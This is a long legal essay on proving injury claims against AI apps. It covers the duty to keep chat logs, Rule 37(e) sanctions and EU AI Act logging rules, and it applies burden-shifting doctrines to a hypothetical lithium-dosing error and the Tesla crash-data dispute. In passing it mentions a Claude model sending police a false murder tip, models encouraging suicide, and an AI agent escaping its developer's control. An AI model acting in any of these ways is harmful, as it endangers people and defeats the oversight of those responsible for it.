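A company that breaks a statute requiring it to keep a log does not automatically breach its duty to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit, according to the official commentary in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, which reproduces the federal rule on lost electronic evidence.

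### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve evidence comes from past court decisions. Rule 37(e) sets out what federal judges can do when a party loses electronic evidence, but it does not create the duty (Grimm, 2015).

A company must start preserving evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Judges consider how much notice it had that a suit was likely and that the information would be relevant. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of early decisions under the current rule, cites a court that wanted more than "an equivocal statement of discontent". A user's thumbs-down on the lithium schedule would therefore probably not trigger the duty to preserve evidence. An email telling customer support that the schedule had put her in hospital probably would, and a lawyer's letter demanding the log almost certainly would.

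She may not have long to send it. If the app deletes conversations after 30 days, and she goes into hospital on the fifth day for three weeks, she comes home with about four days left. She should also write to the developer, because a complaint to the app company does not necessarily put the developer on notice.

In a later ruling in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the case about the cost of restoring emails, the judge held that a company must suspend its routine deletion of records once it expects a lawsuit. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. A hold that covered only the woman's conversation would be too narrow, because her expert also needs the system prompt and the old model. Cen and colleagues list model versions among the things parties have fought over preserving.

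The duty applies to claimants too. Once the woman decides to sue, she has to keep her phone, her screenshots and her copy of the chat.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

Suppose the app company ignored her email and let the policy delete the log. A federal judge would work through these questions:

1. Should the company have kept the information because it could foresee the lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
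3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace?
4. If so, did the loss harm her case? The judge can then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Did the company intend to deprive her of the evidence? Only then can the judge presume that the log would have hurt the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the company.

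The judge reaches the fourth and fifth questions only if the answer to each of the first three is yes. The fifth does not depend on the fourth, because a judge who finds that a company meant to deprive the claimant of the log can infer that losing it harmed the claimant.

Reasonable steps need not be perfect. A company that saved the log and then lost it in a flood or a cyberattack may have done enough, although the judge can ask whether it had prepared for such risks. The judge can also expect more of a company with experienced lawyers than of an individual. An AI company that knew about the injury and left automatic deletion running would find it hard to show that it took reasonable steps.

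The third question often ends the dispute. If the developer still has the conversation, it is not lost, even if the app company deleted its own copy. An outside expert may also be able to recover the data, as one did with a Tesla's missing crash data. The woman's screenshots replace part of the log, but they do not show whether she typed the right tablet strength. A replay cannot show this either, because it starts from what she typed.

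If the log is gone and its loss hurts the woman's case, the judge has several options short of an adverse inference. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes a case in which the judge barred testimony about what a missing stretch of video had shown. A judge could likewise bar the app company's engineer from testifying that the log had contained a warning. In another case, the judge planned to tell jurors that a video was missing through no fault of the person who had asked for it, and that its absence was no reason to doubt his story. A similar instruction would help the woman a lot, because her main problem is that nothing backs up her account of what she typed.

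Judges can also make the company pay the legal costs of the dispute. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, a senior executive had deleted emails in bad faith, and the court added a punitive sanction of $3 million.

If the judge finds only carelessness, these measures cannot include barring the company from offering any evidence on the central issue, because that would have much the same effect as deciding the case against it. The judge can let both sides tell the jury about the missing log, but cannot instruct jurors that they may infer from its absence that its contents would have hurt the company.

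### Why intent is hard to prove

The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows that even a lot of suspicious evidence about a missing record may not be enough. Richard Hoffer said police officers in Yonkers, New York, used a taser on him twice while he lay face down. The officer who fired it testified that each use produces a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the police station she heard another officer, who was holding a USB drive, say, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did."

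The trial judge refused to give an adverse-inference instruction. He thought the first video might never have existed, and noted that the officers had admitted using the taser twice, which made a cover-up less likely. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the judge's decision.

The court also held that the person asking for the instruction has to prove intent only by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard. But it required an intent to keep the evidence from the other side, so proving that someone deleted it on purpose is not enough. The court acknowledged that such intent is "not easy" to prove and that claimants often have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

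In *Perez v. Molina* (S.D.N.Y. 2025), a federal judge in Manhattan found that the defendants had failed to take reasonable steps to keep video footage, that it could not be replaced, and that its loss had harmed the plaintiff. She did not find that they had meant to deprive him of the footage.

Claimants have a better chance when employees put their motives in writing. In an antitrust case over Google's app store, employees had used chats that the company did not save. Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences* reports that when someone in one chat mentioned the duty to preserve messages, a colleague replied, "Ok maybe I take you off this convo." Google had also never checked whether employees were saving relevant chats. The judge, James Donato, found that the company had intended to deprive its opponents of evidence and first ordered it to pay their legal costs for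 the dispute. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that Donato also called an instruction allowing jurors to draw an adverse inference "a reasonable and proportionate remedy".

The woman would need similar messages from the app company to prove why it destroyed a record. This is the same circular problem, because the best evidence is in other records that the company holds.

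Rule 37(e) does not bind state courts, where many of the families suing OpenAI have filed. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is probable. California's standard jury instruction lets jurors count missing evidence against a party if they decide the party intentionally concealed or destroyed it, so the families would have to prove intent, much as they would under Rule 37(e).

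### What does a missing log prove?

Imagine 200 lawsuits like the woman's. The log would show that the company was at fault in 100 of them and not at fault in the other 100. Before anyone looks for the log, the chance that the company was at fault in any one case is 50 per cent.

Suppose that harmful logs go missing half the time, because some companies delete them, while harmless logs go missing 10 per cent of the time, by accident. Out of 100 logs of each kind, 50 harmful and 10 harmless ones would be missing. A juror who knew only that a log was missing should put the chance of fault at 50 in 60, or 83 per cent.

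The general rule is

odds of fault after = odds of fault before × (*h* / *c*)

where *h* is the chance that a harmful log goes missing and *c* is the chance that a harmless one does. In this example, *h* / *c* is 5, which turns even odds into odds of five to one. The starting point matters too. If the woman's other evidence made fault only 20 per cent likely, the same missing log would raise it to about 56 per cent.

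| Why logs go missing | Harmful logs missing | Harmless logs missing | Chance of fault if the log is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some companies delete harmful logs | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 83% |
| Accidents only | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50% |
| Routine deletion removes almost everything | 92 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50.5% |

The row for accidents matches the official commentary, which argues that even gross negligence does not logically support an adverse inference, because a careless company may lose evidence that would have helped it. This is mostly right, but a company that is careless with its logs may also be careless about testing drug doses, so missing logs could still be slight evidence of fault.

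Routine deletion creates a bigger problem because it can hide dishonesty. Suppose the companies that lose 50 harmful and 10 harmless logs adopt a policy of deleting 90 per cent of all logs, and treat the rest as before. They now lose 95 harmful logs and 91 harmless ones, so a missing log raises the chance of fault only to 51 per cent, even though the companies are no more honest than before.

A short retention policy protects a company by destroying most of the evidence before the duty to preserve begins and by weakening any inference from missing evidence. Following such a policy in good faith also counts against a finding of intent. *Amended Rule 37(e)* cites *Barnett v. Deere & Co.*, in which the court refused to find bad faith because the company had destroyed the documents under a routine policy.

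The woman has a stronger argument if the company departed from its own policy. Suppose it normally keeps logs for two years, and 98 per cent of harmless logs from the same week still exist. If harmful logs go missing half the time, the odds of fault become 25 to one, or a probability of about 96 per cent. Her lawyer should therefore ask for the retention policy and a count of the surviving logs from that week, neither of which would reveal anyone else's conversation.

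She could also challenge the policy. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), a rifle manufacturer had routinely destroyed customer complaints and gun inspection reports after three years. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether that period was reasonable for such records, whether people had already sued over similar complaints, and whether the company had adopted the policy in bad faith. If several users had already complained about lithium doses, the app company should have foreseen another claim. But the current rule came long after *Lewy*, and under it a federal judge must also find intent before allowing an adverse inference about electronic logs.

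Adverse inferences help a jury estimate what lost evidence contained, and they are also meant to deter people from destroying it. In *Hoffer*, the Second Circuit quoted an earlier description of their "prophylactic and punitive purposes". But an adverse inference cannot deter a company from adopting a short retention policy before anyone is hurt, because the company has no duty to preserve anything at that point. Lawmakers who want the logs to exist therefore have to require companies to keep them.

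### The EU's record-keeping rules

The EU's AI Act does this for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It puts most of the duties on the "provider", the company that markets a system under its own name. In the lithium case that would probably be the app company, although it did not train the model. A hospital that used the app to treat patients would be a "deployer" under the Act.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
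|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation and other compliance records | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |

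None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

An app that calculates drug doses would probably count as a medical device, which would make it high-risk if it needs an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot that answers a question about lithium probably would not, so the families suing OpenAI would gain little from similar rules. The July changes also allow the European Commission to limit duties under Articles 12, 18 and 19 for some products if other EU safety laws give equivalent protection.

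Even a company that complies with the law might not record what the woman needs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logging that helps to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A dosing app could record the time of each question and any error codes without saving the conversation. The woman could argue that nobody can spot a dangerous dose without the text of the answer. That seems right, but Article 12 does not explicitly require companies to save it.

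The six-month minimum is also much shorter than the time an injured person has to sue. Under EU product liability law, she has three years from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the app gave her the schedule in March 2029 and she understood the problem at once, she could sue until March 2032, but the company could delete the log in September 2029, two and a half years before her time ran out.

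A claimant might argue that the company should have kept the log longer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* quotes the requirement that providers keep logs for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Drug errors can take time to discover, so a dosing app arguably needs a longer period than a program that sorts job applications. But the article makes an exception where data protection law requires otherwise, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same exception for deployers, so a company could argue that privacy rules required it to delete the log.

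The provider has to keep the documentation much longer, for ten years under Article 18 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but it has to make it available to national authorities, not to injured people. These records could show how the company designed and tested the app, but not what the app told the woman.

Regulators can sometimes stop records from disappearing. Under the 2026 changes, the EU's AI Office can order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents it needs to check whether they are following the Act. The Office can use the information it collects only for that purpose, so it could not pass a log to the woman's lawyer. But the company would still have the log when she asked a court to order its disclosure.

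### Do American reporting laws help?

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on safety. These laws could help claimants by creating records, but they mostly concern disasters, not individual injuries.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most reportable incidents involve catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report if losing control of a model injures someone, but they would not have to report one patient's lithium poisoning.

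The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. That exemption would not by itself stop a judge from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy, but an injured person might never learn that a report exists. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the reporting law. Whistleblowers can sue separately over retaliation, which may encourage employees to speak up and serve as witnesses for claimants. The law also requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, so a claimant could later ask a court for it.

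New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It lets them redact trade secrets from their published frameworks, and it does not give injured people a right to sue.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor's finding that a developer had ignored its own safety procedures would be better evidence than the developer's description of those procedures. But a claimant could use the finding only if it became public or a court ordered the developer to disclose it. She also probably could not sue under the Illinois law itself, because American courts seldom infer a right to sue from a regulatory statute that does not expressly grant one.

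In many states, a claimant can still use a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Laws about catastrophes would be a poor fit for a dosing error but might fit better if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and injured someone.

### The 2019 proposal to presume what a missing log would show

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that advised the European Commission, proposed a remedy for missing records in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It recommended that producers build logging into a product if the records would typically be essential for finding out whether one of the product's risks had caused harm. If the log was missing, or the company refused reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever the injured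 person needed the log to prove, unless the company could disprove it.

The group gives the example of two self-driving cars that normally exchange signals to decide which enters a lane first. They crash, and the owner of one refuses to disclose its data to the injured owner of the other. The court would presume that the first car had told the second to go ahead and then gone first. If the first car had never recorded its signals, its owner might have to pay for the same reason, but could recover the money from the manufacturer.

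This presumption would go well beyond Rule 37(e), because the injured person would not have to prove that the company expected a lawsuit or meant to hide anything, and it would cover events that nobody recorded. The new EU Product Liability Directive adopts a narrower version that lets a court presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

In the lithium case, the court would presume that the woman typed the right tablet strength and received no warning, because the log would have settled those points. It would not presume that the schedule rather than the ibuprofen poisoned her. It also would not presume that the company had skipped a safety test, because a conversation log would not record that.

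The presumption could make a company pay when it had done nothing wrong. In the example of routine deletion above, 90 of the 182 missing logs would have cleared their companies. Those 90 companies would lose on that point unless they could disprove the presumption another way. The argument for accepting such mistakes is that each company could have avoided them by keeping its logs. That argument is weak if another law required the company to delete them, or if it could not have known they would matter.

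Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping more logs. European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. A store of conversations about bipolar disorder would be valuable to a blackmailer, and nearly all of it would concern people who never sue anyone. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies opposed logging for an AI-equipped doll because the harm of recording children's conversations would outweigh the value of the evidence.

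OpenAI raised privacy concerns when a court ordered it in 2025 to keep chats that users had deleted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege" to protect users. Cen and colleagues point out that the company had itself used people's queries as training data. That weakens OpenAI's complaint, but users still have a real interest in privacy.

Storage cost is a weaker objection when the records are text. If the health app handled a million conversations a month, averaging 20 kilobytes each, three years of logs would take up 720 gigabytes. Storing them would cost roughly $15 a month, at about two cents per gigabyte. Video from a delivery robot, or the activations computed for every answer, would need far more space. Companies also have to secure what they keep and may have to search it for lawsuits. Rule 37(e) was partly a response to companies that had spent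 heavily on preserving data because they feared severe sanctions.

A company could limit the privacy risk without deleting everything after a month. It could keep conversations about drug doses for three years, encrypt them, and require two senior employees to approve any access. It could also add a button that lets users report an injury and exempts that conversation from deletion.

European users can already ask for something similar. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can request a copy of her data. If the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can also require the company to keep it and restrict its use. But she has to ask before the company deletes the log, and someone recovering from lithium poisoning may not think to do so in time.

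## When have courts moved the burden of proof to the party holding the evidence?

In the English case of *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The boy sued, but without the stones he could not prove their value. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise. In *Blatch v. Archer* (1774), Lord Mansfield said more generally that courts should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce.

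The goldsmith withheld the stones, so that case resembles the adverse inferences described above. Courts have also moved some or all of the burden of proof when nobody hid or destroyed anything, often because the defendant was better placed to know what had happened.

### When an accident is evidence of carelessness

*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident alone. Traditionally, the accident must be a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control must have caused it, and the injured person must not have contributed to it.

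In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress who was injured when a bottle exploded in her hand as she put it in a refrigerator. She could not identify a careless act by the bottling company, and a restaurant employee had thrown away the broken glass. But an engineer from the bottle manufacturer testified that the standard tests for hidden flaws were "pretty near" infallible, and the bottling company refilled used bottles without repeating the tests. The court concluded that careful bottlers do not ordinarily sell bottles that explode.

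In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, the bottle had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours, so the company no longer controlled it. The court held that control at the time of the alleged carelessness was enough, as long as Escola showed that nobody had damaged the bottle since and that she had handled it carefully. She did not have to rule out every remote possibility. The company presented evidence of its precautions, but the court left the jury to decide whether that evidence outweighed the inference of carelessness. A later history of the same name puts the jury's award at $2,900.

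Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court's reasoning was roundabout. He wrote that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process well enough to challenge a company's evidence of care. If juries could find against the company regardless of that evidence, the company was already liable without negligence in practice, and he wanted the court to say so openly. The court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963.

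Five months after *Escola*, the same court decided *Ybarra v. Spangard*. Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and his arm later became partly paralysed. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him, or how. The defendants argued that he therefore could not use res ipsa loquitur against any of them.

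The court disagreed and placed a "burden of initial explanation" on everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment that might have hurt him. It relied on the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who justified the doctrine by arguing that the chief evidence is "practically accessible" to the defendant but not to the injured person. After a second trial, the judge found against all the defendants, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

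Res ipsa loquitur mainly shifts the burden of production. In *Burr v. Sherwin Williams*, the Supreme Court of California explained that the defendant has to offer enough evidence to balance the inference of carelessness. If the evidence is then evenly balanced, the claimant still loses.

### When the maker must defend its product

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California moved the burden of persuasion as well. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular driver of a loader, a machine that lifts building materials, on sloping ground. When the load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would make it harder for a driver to escape.

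The jury found for the defendants, but the Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a design defect too narrowly. It held that a claimant can prove such a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been.

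The court reasoned that these are mostly technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer", and that strict liability was meant to spare injured people the difficulty of proving negligence. Few other American states have followed California, so claimants elsewhere often have to prove that a safer design was available.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, had already shifted a different burden in its *Hühnerpest decision* (1968), known in English as the fowl-pest case. A vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest in November 1963. The disease broke out a few days later and killed more than 4,000 of them. The vaccine contained active virus, and nobody could establish why. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer and could not prove that it had been careless.

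The court held that once a claimant proves that a defect arising on the manufacturer's side caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. It reasoned that the manufacturer runs the production process and can investigate it, while an outsider cannot. German courts still apply this rule. Lenz and Bertram report in *Product liability* that the court confirmed it in 2023, when it rejected a claim over a broken hip prosthesis.

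### When nobody knows who caused the harm

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California moved the burden of proof to two hunters who had carelessly fired toward their companion, Charles Summers. A pellet hit Summers in the eye, but nobody could tell which hunter had fired it. The court made each hunter liable for all the damage unless he could prove that he had not caused it. Otherwise, both could have escaped liability by blaming each other. The court added that defendants are ordinarily "in a far better position" to show which of them caused an injury.

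But the hunters probably knew no more than Summers did, as the court acknowledged in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and decades later neither she nor they could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The companies argued that the burden could shift only to defendants with better access to the evidence, but the court disagreed.

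The court also thought it would be unfair to make one of 200 companies pay for everything. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 20 per cent of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award, unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already done so by showing it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

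The court's main reason was that careless companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent claimant. It added that the companies had helped make the proof unavailable by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear. Justice Frank Richardson, writing for the three dissenters on the seven-judge court, objected that the companies were no more able to disprove causation than the claimants were to prove it, so shifting the burden guaranteed that the claimants would win on that point.

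### Proving causation without scientific proof

A court can also leave the burden with the claimant but accept weaker evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), usually called *Sanofi Pasteur*, concerned a man who developed multiple sclerosis after receiving a hepatitis B vaccine. There was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. Bristows' *European Court says scientific proof of causation is not required* (2017) explains that France's highest civil court had asked what claimants must prove in such cases.

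The EU court held that national judges may still find a defect and a causal link if the evidence is serious, specific and consistent. They can consider how soon the disease followed the vaccination, whether the patient or his family had a history of it, and how many similar cases people have reported. Requiring scientific proof would make it too hard for injured people to use their rights.

But a country cannot automatically treat causation as proved whenever a claimant shows facts from a fixed list. Freshfields' *ECJ grapples with causative principles in the pharmaceutical context* explains that judges must check in each case that the evidence is strong enough. An automatic rule would conflict with the directive in force at the time, which required the injured person to prove causation. The presumptions in the EU's new product liability law come from the legislation itself.

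The timing would help the woman with lithium poisoning, because she fell ill on the fifth day of the schedule. Her years of taking lithium without being poisoned would also help. The ibuprofen would count against her. Reports from other users would be useful, but the companies probably hold most of them.

### What the woman would have to prove first

Under any of these rules, she would have to prove part of her case before she could make the companies answer, even though they hold the evidence.

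| Rule | What she would have to show | What a company would then have to do | Who loses if the evidence is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res ipsa loquitur (*Escola*, *Ybarra*) | Careful companies' apps do not ordinarily give such an answer, and she did not cause the error | Offer evidence that it was careful | She does |
| *Barker* | The app's design caused the poisoning | Prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | The company |
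| Fowl-pest case | A defect arising on the company's side caused the poisoning | Prove that it was not at fault | The company |
| *Summers* | Both companies were careless, and one of them caused the poisoning | Prove that it did not cause it | The company |
| *Sindell* | One of many identical products poisoned her, and she has sued the makers of a substantial share | Prove that its product was not the one | The company, for its market share |
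| *Sanofi Pasteur* | Serious, specific and consistent evidence of the defect and of causation | Challenge that evidence or point to another cause | She does |

*Barker* would probably help her most in California, if the court treats the app as a product. If she argued that the app should have sent every lithium question to a pharmacist, the company would have to prove that this would have been worse overall, for instance because patients would miss more doses while waiting for an answer. She would still have to prove that the app's design led to the schedule and that the schedule poisoned her.

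### Does a wrong dose speak for itself?

It is mostly unclear how far courts will extend these cases to AI. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that American courts have only started to decide the first major group of injury suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

Res ipsa loquitur depends on how much more often careless companies cause a particular kind of accident than careful ones do. In *Escola*, the tests were nearly infallible, so a flawed bottle suggested that someone had not tested it. No test of a language model is that reliable, so a wrong dose is weaker evidence of carelessness. The odds rule used above for missing logs also works here, with the error rates of careless and careful companies' apps replacing the rates at which logs go missing. The figures below are invented.

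| Companies that are careless | Dangerous answers per 10,000, careless companies | Dangerous answers per 10,000, careful companies | Chance that the company was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 33% |

In the bottom row, careless companies' apps make the error twice as often as careful companies' apps, but the company was still probably careful. The woman could learn from a replay only how often this app makes the error. To use res ipsa loquitur, she would also need evidence of how often a careful company's app makes it, perhaps from published tests of several chatbots.

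Her argument would be stronger if she focused on the whole app instead of the model. A simple program could compare each schedule with the patient's prescription and block anything above the prescribed dose. Such a check would rarely fail, so a doubled dose would suggest that the app company had not installed one, much as the bottling company had not retested its used bottles. The company might reply that no practical check existed, but the court in *Escola* said that if testing used bottles was not commercially practicable, the company should not reuse them. By the same reasoning, an app that cannot check doses reliably should not recommend them.

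Ramakrishnan doubts that "exclusive control" does much to distinguish careless AI developers from careful ones. He prefers a newer American version of the doctrine, under which the court considers whether such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by a class of people or companies that includes the defendant. But he thinks judges need more specific guidance, and proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the claimant would meet her burden of production on breach, and a jury could find for her without expert evidence on that point.

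He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers seriously harmful behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. A model that encourages someone to kill himself would meet both definitions. The lithium schedule would fit the second better, because patients clearly expect a health app not to double a dose by mistake. A pharmacist who did so would usually be careless, not criminal.

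Many states have a similar rule for products, under which an obvious malfunction can be evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan wants such a rule in negligence law partly because product liability may not cover models that a company uses internally. Suppose the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police had brought detectives to an innocent woman's door. She had bought nothing from Anthropic, but she could argue that the model had malfunctioned, since knowingly giving police a false tip can be a crime. She would still need to have suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers.

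His proposal would also make finding a machine-learning expert less important. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside testers used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models. The woman would still have to persuade the jury that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury.

### Several companies and a user

The court in *Ybarra* limited its ruling to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious during medical treatment. Its reasoning still looks useful against two companies that blame each other, since both controlled part of the system that gave the woman her schedule. She was awake and took screenshots, but she could not see the system prompt or the safety classifier, just as Ybarra could not see who was moving his shoulder. A stronger objection to applying *Ybarra* here is that the people in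 an operating theatre can say what they saw, whereas the app company may not know how the developer trained its model.

The developer could also argue that the app company changed the model. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California refused to apply res ipsa loquitur because a claimant injured by something the defendant no longer controls must prove that its condition has not changed. This argument would matter most for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer loses control of it, much as the bottling company lost control of its bottles, and the app company can retrain it. Comparing the hash of the app company's copy with the original's would show whether the weights had changed. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer still controls it and would have to argue that the system prompt was to blame.

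The woman probably would not need *Summers* against these two companies. If the developer's model produced the schedule and the app company carelessly failed to check it, both may have helped cause the poisoning, and she would not have to choose between them. *Summers* would matter more if the app divided questions among models from several developers and did not record which one had answered.

Suppose the app sends 70 per cent of its questions to model A and 30 per cent to model B. If both developers were careless, *Summers* would require each to prove that its model had not given the answer. Under *Sindell*, by analogy, they might pay 70 and 30 per cent of the damages. But the companies in *Sindell* had all used the same formula, and two models can make the same error at very different rates. Suppose replay shows that A gives the dangerous schedule once in 1,000 runs and B gives it ten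 times. Out of 10,000 questions to the app, A would then give about 7 dangerous answers and B about 30, so the chance that the woman's answer came from B is 30 in 37, or 81 per cent. She could try to prove causation against B's developer in the ordinary way.

The woman would also have to show that she did not cause the error by typing the wrong tablet strength in her question, just as Escola had to show that she had handled the bottle carefully. If she did make a mistake, she might still win, because many American states now reduce a careless claimant's damages instead of rejecting her claim. *Barker* also covers foreseeable uses of a product, and a company that sells a dosing app can easily foresee typing errors.

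### What the companies could disprove

A company that has to disprove carelessness can rely on its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model, without having to explain why the model doubled the dose. It should have records of all three, so giving it the burden of proof would bring out much of the evidence that the woman struggles to obtain through discovery.

Disproving causation would be much harder. If a judge made the developer prove that the missing safety test would not have prevented the error, the developer might be unable to do so and would lose because it had the burden of proof. Richardson's objection in *Sindell* would then apply to AI too.

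Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks courts can handle uncertain causation without entirely new rules. He compares it to medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether the right treatment would have cured the patient. Some courts award damages in those cases for the lost chance of recovery. If a lithium test would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the poisoning, the woman would recover nothing under the ordinary rule, but $400,000 of a $1 million loss under this approach. However, American courts that accept the approach have mostly confined it to medical cases, and she would need evidence for the 40 per cent figure.

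Herbosch also argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from what the maker intended, like a crack in a single bottle. The woman would then not have to show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. She would still need to see the data to prove that it was inadequate and to connect it to the answer she received.

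## What happened in product cases where the maker held the evidence?

Chatbot injury cases are too new to show how disputes over evidence usually end. Earlier disputes involving carmakers, a post office and social media companies show how claimants obtained the records and how much the records helped.

### Tesla and the missing crash data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

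Within minutes of a fatal crash, the Tesla involved sent the company a "collision snapshot", a file of camera video and other data from just before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as is standard for Teslas.

The police did not get the snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), an account hostile to Tesla and based on trial transcripts, reports that the investigator, David Riso, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso testified that the lawyer said no and told him what to write in a letter instead. The letter did not ask for the snapshot. That June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.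 The technician later swore that he had never switched on the computer holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened after the family sued.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Benavides Leon's family sues Tesla |
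| May 2023 | The claimants start asking for crash data and a video reconstruction |
| March and May 2024 | At two hearings, the claimants press for the missing material, and Tesla says it has no more log data |
| August 2024 | The claimants get the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers, and the claimants' experts then recover the whole snapshot |
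| April 2025 | Judge Beth Bloom orders Tesla to pay the claimants' costs for the dispute |

A hacker known online as greentheonly, who takes Tesla computers apart as a hobby, found the file. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla had proposed switching the computer on to see what it contained. The hacker objected because it might then update itself and overwrite the file, and he worked from a copy instead. Within minutes, he found the key data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

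Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy". At the trial, according to Law360, a Tesla software manager said someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why.

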